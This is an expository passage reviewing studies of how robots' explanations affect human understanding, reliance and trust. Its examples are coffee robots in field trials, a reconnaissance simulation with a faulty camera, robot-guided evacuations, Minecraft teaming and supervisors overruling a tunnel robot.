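For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues placed a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Unlike the bins, it ran by itself. The researchers programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made others they had not planned. Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions and saw 43 errors. They reacted visibly to 42 of the errors, most often by smiling, talking, leaning in or trying to help.

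The robot took two cups at a time so that nobody would burn their fingers, and gripped them tightly so as not to drop them. It gave no reasons for either action, and some customers thought both were faults. One sentence on the ordering screen could have explained each.

Real faults are harder to explain, because the robot first has to notice them. In one case, the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed hot water. It could not have told the customer what was wrong, because its program had not registered an error, but the customer could tell. People often diagnosed errors aloud, but a robot that relies on them to do so will learn little from someone who is alone. Groups offered information beyond the fact that something had gone wrong for 22 of the 23 errors they saw, while people on their own did so for only 3 of 20.

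People physically helped the robot with 44 percent of the errors. The robot could not detect this help, so some of it caused new errors, which the helpers then blamed on the robot. They needed to know whether to help and, if so, how. The robot could tell them with a message such as "Please don't touch the cup, I am about to try again", without having to identify why it failed.

Staff have to deal with a broken robot after customers have walked away. Stiber and colleagues cite field observations in Japan, where workers faced errors in coffee robots, often daily, and had to work out the repairs themselves. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a talking robot called Basil, which took orders for a coffee machine for five weeks at a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England.

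The written instructions for switching Basil on left out a step. Staff who knew that a switch at the back would reset the system could fix that fault in a moment, but not everyone knew. When the coffee machine broke down in the second week, the person setting it up had never done so before and did not know what to do. The software sent automatic fault alerts to the researchers, who were far away and had to contact the staff, so the people beside the robot heard what was wrong after the researchers did.

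Staff also had to help residents with a tablet whose text was too small, and repeat what Basil said when lunchtime noise drowned it out. One resident got no coffee after taking the cup away too early, and another got none because the robot could not hear him. The robot was supposed to free staff to spend time with residents, but for a while it added to their workload.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare talking to customers with and without stories. They served 44 coffees to 32 people, most of whom never came back, and collected seven exit interviews, two of them with staff. That was too little data for the comparison, which shows how easily a field trial can lose the controlled result that a laboratory study would have produced. The account of what staff lacked also rests on very few people.

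### Who needed an answer, and what they could do with it

| Setting | Who wanted an answer | Time available | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Planners and engineers | Hours | Change the next plan |
| Underwater survey | Remote operator | Often minutes, depending on the link | Wait, or abort the mission |
| Automated car | Passenger | Seconds | Look up, relax or worry |
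| Moving bins | Passers-by | As long as they cared to stay | Use, avoid or oppose the robot |
| Hallway coffee robot | Customers | About five minutes | Wait, help or leave |
| Housing-complex coffee robot | Bistro staff | Moments between customers | Reset it or call for help |

The underwater operator and the bistro worker may both have a few minutes, but they need different explanations. The operator cannot touch the vehicle and has to judge whether its behaviour is normal, so several possible reasons are useful. The bistro worker can see that the robot has stopped and wants to know which switch to press, so a list of possible causes would only slow her down. What a person can do next seems to be at least as good a guide to an explanation's content as how long they have to read it.

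A designer can work this out before a trial, but will have to use judgment to estimate how much difference the explanation makes. Kim and colleagues compared displays on real roads, but they measured passengers' experience rather than their performance on a task. The studies in the sea loch, on the plaza and with the two coffee robots did not compare people who received explanations with people who did not.

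Field trials have been better at showing how messages fail to reach the people who need them. The underwater vehicle dropped out of contact, Basil was too quiet at lunchtime, and the fault alerts went to the wrong people. Giving better reasons would not have solved any of these problems. A rescue service could check for such problems on a training day with its search drone by noting which messages reached the supervisor, whether she could read them in the rain, and whether she knew what to do about them.

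## Do explanations make people rely on robots more wisely?

A supervisor who understands every message from her search drone may still make poor decisions. A clear explanation could lead her to accept a false sighting as readily as a real one.

Appropriate reliance means following the robot when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes two failures. Disuse means not relying on a robot that would do the job better than the person, and misuse means relying on one that would do it worse. Researchers often measure compliance (the share of the robot's recommendations that a person follows) or ask people how much they trust the robot. Neither measure shows whether reliance is appropriate, because people can follow bad advice and trust a faulty robot.

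### When more trust causes more mistakes

Suppose a drone photographs 100 shapes on a hillside and labels each one as a person or a rock. The supervisor accepts some labels without looking and judges the other pictures herself, getting 80 percent of them right. If she starts to trust the drone more, she accepts 80 labels instead of 40:

| | Mistakes if she accepts 40 labels | Mistakes if she accepts 80 labels |
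|---|---|---|
| Drone is right 95% of the time | 2 + 12 = 14 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Drone is right 60% of the time | 16 + 12 = 28 | 32 + 4 = 36 |

In each sum, the first number counts the drone's mistakes and the second counts hers. More trust prevents six mistakes with the accurate drone and causes eight with the inaccurate one. It would make no difference with a drone that was right 80 percent of the time, because she is right equally often.

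These figures assume that she picks the labels to accept at random. Suppose instead that the inaccurate drone's explanations let her accept the 60 correct labels and judge only the 40 wrong ones herself. If she still gets 80 percent of those right, she makes 8 mistakes, as few as with the far better drone. An explanation that shows her which labels to doubt therefore helps her more than one that raises or lowers her trust in all of them.

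### A reconnaissance robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations in an online simulation. In each of three missions, participants searched eight buildings in a town for intelligence. A robot scanned each building for chemical weapons and gunmen and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to wear protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on or take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to restart the search.

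One version of the robot was always right. Another had a camera that missed gunmen, so it declared some dangerous buildings safe but never declared a safe building dangerous. It misjudged 16.7 percent of buildings. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) later put its accuracy slightly lower, at 80 percent, in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*.

The robot worked out the probability of danger from its sensor readings, then weighed the risk of injury against the delay from wearing the gear. Sentence templates turned parts of this calculation into explanations. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), compares four versions, with 202 participants and much of the same data:

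- No explanation: the robot said only whether the building was safe.
- Two sensors: it also reported what its chemical sensor and camera had found.
- Three sensors: it added what its microphone had picked up, such as a friendly conversation.
- Confidence: it gave the probability that its assessment was right, such as 78 percent.

With the faulty robot, the results were:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
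|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The papers do not say how often people followed bad advice, but these averages imply it. Every correct decision is either good advice followed or bad advice overruled, so:

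bad advice followed = (advice followed − correct decisions + bad advice given) ÷ 2

Without explanations, this gives (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) ÷ 2, or 9.5 percent of all decisions. Since 16.7 percent of the recommendations were wrong, people followed about 57 percent of the bad ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
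| Bad advice followed | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |
| Good advice overruled | 22% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

These figures are estimates because they assume that every group received the same share of bad advice. Assuming an error rate of 20 percent instead of 16.7 gives the same pattern, in which the two better explanations reduced both misuse and disuse.

Overall compliance reflected little of this improvement because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. It rose by at most ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) advises researchers to combine a trust questionnaire with a behavioural measure such as compliance. The reconnaissance results suggest that they should also measure compliance with good and bad advice separately.

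### Why some explanations helped and others did not

With the two-sensor report, people who noticed that the camera was unreliable still couldn't tell whether there was a gunman in the next building. They could only wear the gear every time or take the risk. The microphone gave people a second source of evidence. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, they knew to put on the gear.

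The confidence figure worked for a related reason. When the camera missed a gunman, its reading sometimes conflicted with the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong answer. Participants could learn a simple rule, such as ignoring any assessment below 75 percent. However, they could not tell from the figure that the camera was at fault, so someone who had to repair the robot would have learned more from the three sensor readings. Even so, people who saw the figure rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those without explanations.

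Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in the perfect one, which averaged between 6.2 and 6.6. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. The ratings may also reflect how well the missions went. In Gurney and colleagues' analysis of the reconnaissance data, people whose share of correct choices was ten percentage points higher rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, although it had not treated them any better. The analysis allowed for the version of the robot and how often people followed it. A manager would not have guessed from the trust ratings alone that one robot had a broken camera.

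Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. People followed 93.4 percent of its recommendations without explanations, and they still didn't follow all of them when it gave reasons.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers added the two successful explanations after seeing the two-sensor version fail, so they recruited those participants later than the first group without explanations. The companion paper excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all from groups with explanations. If the least patient people dropped out, the explanations may look more effective than they were. Still, the benefits are large, and the failure of the two-sensor version shows that adding text alone was not enough.

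Gurney and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a robot learned from its errors while people searched 45 buildings. People made no better decisions when the robot explained only its assessment. They did significantly better when it also explained what it had learned. For example, it explained that it had updated its model after a mistake but would still give the same recommendation if its sensors picked up the same readings, so participants could expect the mistake to happen again.

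### Following a robot that has just failed

Participants in the reconnaissance study found out after each building whether the robot had been right. People escaping from a fire may have only one decision to make, and earlier studies suggest that a robot's past performance can affect that decision surprisingly little.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), 26 people followed a guide robot through a building, and half of them saw it perform poorly. Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), describes a robot that went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. The team then filled a hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building,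 away from the signed doorway they had entered through.

The researchers also tried more obvious failures. Some participants followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the emergency persuaded people not to follow. Participants may have realised they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought following the robot was part of the experiment. The robot gave no reasons, so the study shows how much people may rely on a robot without an explanation.

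Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, added reasons in an online simulation. The robot first led people to a meeting room by a needlessly long route. When an emergency began, it pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. There were about 60 people in each group:

| What the robot told people | Followed the robot |
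|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| An invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is an empty reason, since people can already see that the speaker is a robot. It did not produce a significant increase over silence or the plain invitation, so the result is weak evidence that people will accept any sentence containing "because". The last two messages worked significantly better than silence, although the figure for silence came from an earlier experiment.

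The two exits were the same distance away, so the most persuasive message suggested an advantage that did not exist, and people could not check it before choosing. Because either exit would have been fine, the experiment measured persuasion and not whether people relied on the robot appropriately. A second test compared this short message with one that also described the emergency, the robot's training and its camera. The longer message did not persuade more people, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

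The crowd probably explains part of the difference between 12 percent in the simulation and everyone in the building, since the people in the building had nobody running the other way. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), argues that people may act differently in a real emergency, so researchers need to confirm simulation results with real robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), a smoke alarm surprised participants in an experiment with a robot, which then offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The study had 112 participants in all, and Nayyar and colleagues report that about 95 percent followed the robot.

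A persuasive explanation can achieve little if nearly everyone already follows a robot in a real building. A more useful message would make people stop following a robot that had lost its way, but the 2020 experiment tested only messages that encouraged them to follow.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured both how well people worked with a robot and how they rated it. Participants built a four-level house in Minecraft with a software-controlled robot that gathered and made materials. The robot either gave no explanation, displayed a short phrase about its current status, or displayed the decision tree it used to choose its actions.

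In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. Neither improved their perception of the current scene, which they could already see on the screen.

Another 30 people then had to build the house while the explanations appeared. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built it alone. Even the novices had played the game for at least 20 hours.

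| | Effect of explanations on building time | Ratings of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster with the status phrase; no benefit from the tree | Higher with the tree than with no explanation |
| Experts | Slower with explanations | Higher with the tree than with no explanation |

The tree helped people who were only watching, but reading it took time when they had a house to build. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict what a cooperative robot would do, so the explanations only distracted them. Experts were also slower when the display included the robot's predictions of their actions as well as the rules it used to choose its own.

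The ratings did not reflect any of this. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, and the researchers combined them. People rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation, although both ran the same program. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the tree for everyone and slowed down the experts.

The groups were small, and the researchers defined them after collecting the data. The task also measured speed with a helpful robot, so it cannot show whether explanations help experts notice a robot's mistakes. A delay of a few seconds could be worthwhile if it prevented a mistake.

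What makes people trust a robot can also differ from what makes it perform well. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety locks, using 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One part of the robot's software learned the order of the steps. Another learned the forces involved, because a camera cannot show how hard a hand presses on a cap. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* reports that the robot performed best with both parts.

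Edmonds and colleagues asked people who had watched the robot to rate their trust in it and to predict its actions in new attempts without explanations. People trusted the robot more when they saw detailed, real-time displays of its internal decisions than when they read a summary. But the explanations that best promoted trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to performance. A tidy display of the steps could therefore reassure someone even while the gripper was pressing too lightly to release the lock.

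### Novices and experts taking over from a robot

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured when supervisors intervene to overrule a robot and whether intervening helps. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, where it would eventually get stuck or choose a poor route. They could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The software then calculated how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored as a result.

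Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced people, often because the robot had stopped or was near a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover. On average, the robot explored no more ground after novices intervened than it would have alone, while intermediate and experienced people improved its performance. Novices were still confident, averaging 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for the intermediate group. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

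Only five participants were experienced, and eight of the 27 gave no confidence ratings. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the robot's explanations, so the study cannot show whether reasons would have made the novices more patient. It does suggest that an explanation such as "Blocked by a wall; trying a second route for 20 seconds" could help by telling novices what experienced operators had learned to expect. Most participants, especially novices, preferred a robot that asked for help when it needed it.

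### Do explanations invite trust that the robot has not earned?

Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may make people trust robots too much. A robot that gives reasons can seem more capable than it is, and people may accept the reasons without examining them. Wang, Pynadath and Hill cite an earlier study of automation by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people heard the explanation before they started. The explanation could not help them identify particular errors, so it served as an excuse for mistakes, and they trusted the unreliable system more.

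Some evidence also suggests that explanations can make people less watchful. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), people had to supervise a new robot while doing a task of their own. Those given an explanation of its behaviour were more likely to concentrate on their own task during the first trials, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference disappeared as participants gained experience, and it did not show up in their survey answers. Watching the robot less saves effort if it works well, but during those first trials people had seen little evidence that it would.

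People may trust a robot more when its explanation sounds useful, whether or not they can check it. This claim has better support than the broader claim that any explanation increases trust, which does not fit the results. The two-sensor reports left trust in the faulty reconnaissance robot unchanged, and Winikoff's full explanations did not raise trust above the level without explanations. Designers have three main ways to reduce the risk that people trust a robot because of explanations they cannot check.

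A robot can help people decide when to rely on it by stating its uncertainty. In the reconnaissance experiment, people working with the faulty robot made more correct decisions with this explanation than with any other, although the difference from the three-sensor reports was not significant. It worked because the robot tended to be less confident when it was wrong. But suppose a search drone's only camera is out of focus and no other sensor contradicts it. The drone could report with 95 percent confidence that a gully is empty when it isn't, and the supervisor would have less reason to look again than if it had given no figure. Engineers therefore need to check that the drone is right about 95 percent of the time when it reports that confidence, including in fog and with damaged equipment. Even an accurate figure helps only if people use it, and Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by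 Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored the robot's stated confidence.

The robot can also give people evidence to check for themselves. The contrast between two and three sensors supports doing so when the evidence can reveal the robot's mistake. Another picture from the same blurred camera would add little, while a thermal image might show the walker. People must also be able to interpret the evidence in time. Many of DroneResponse's viewers accepted a false sighting even though its camera picture was available, and someone in a smoke-filled corridor cannot inspect two exits before choosing one. In such cases, designers should not rely on the person to catch the robot's error.

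Training has the weakest direct support of the three. The experienced operators in Jiang and colleagues' study intervened more effectively, but they had chosen to work with robots, and years of practice are different from a short course. Participants in the 2016 evacuation study saw the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room, but this was not enough to make them rely on it wisely, and they had no practice in deciding when to disobey it. The safety driver who became more cautious around the cyclist had a better opportunity to learn, because he could compare the concept display with the car's behaviour over several runs.

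A rescue service could give its supervisors similar practice by including false sightings, each with the picture and confidence figure that the drone would send. Supervisors would learn after each decision whether they had been right. To find out whether the training worked, the service would need to compare trained and untrained supervisors on new sightings, counting both the false ones they accepted and the real ones they rejected. If it counted only accepted false sightings, a supervisor could get a perfect score by rejecting every sighting.
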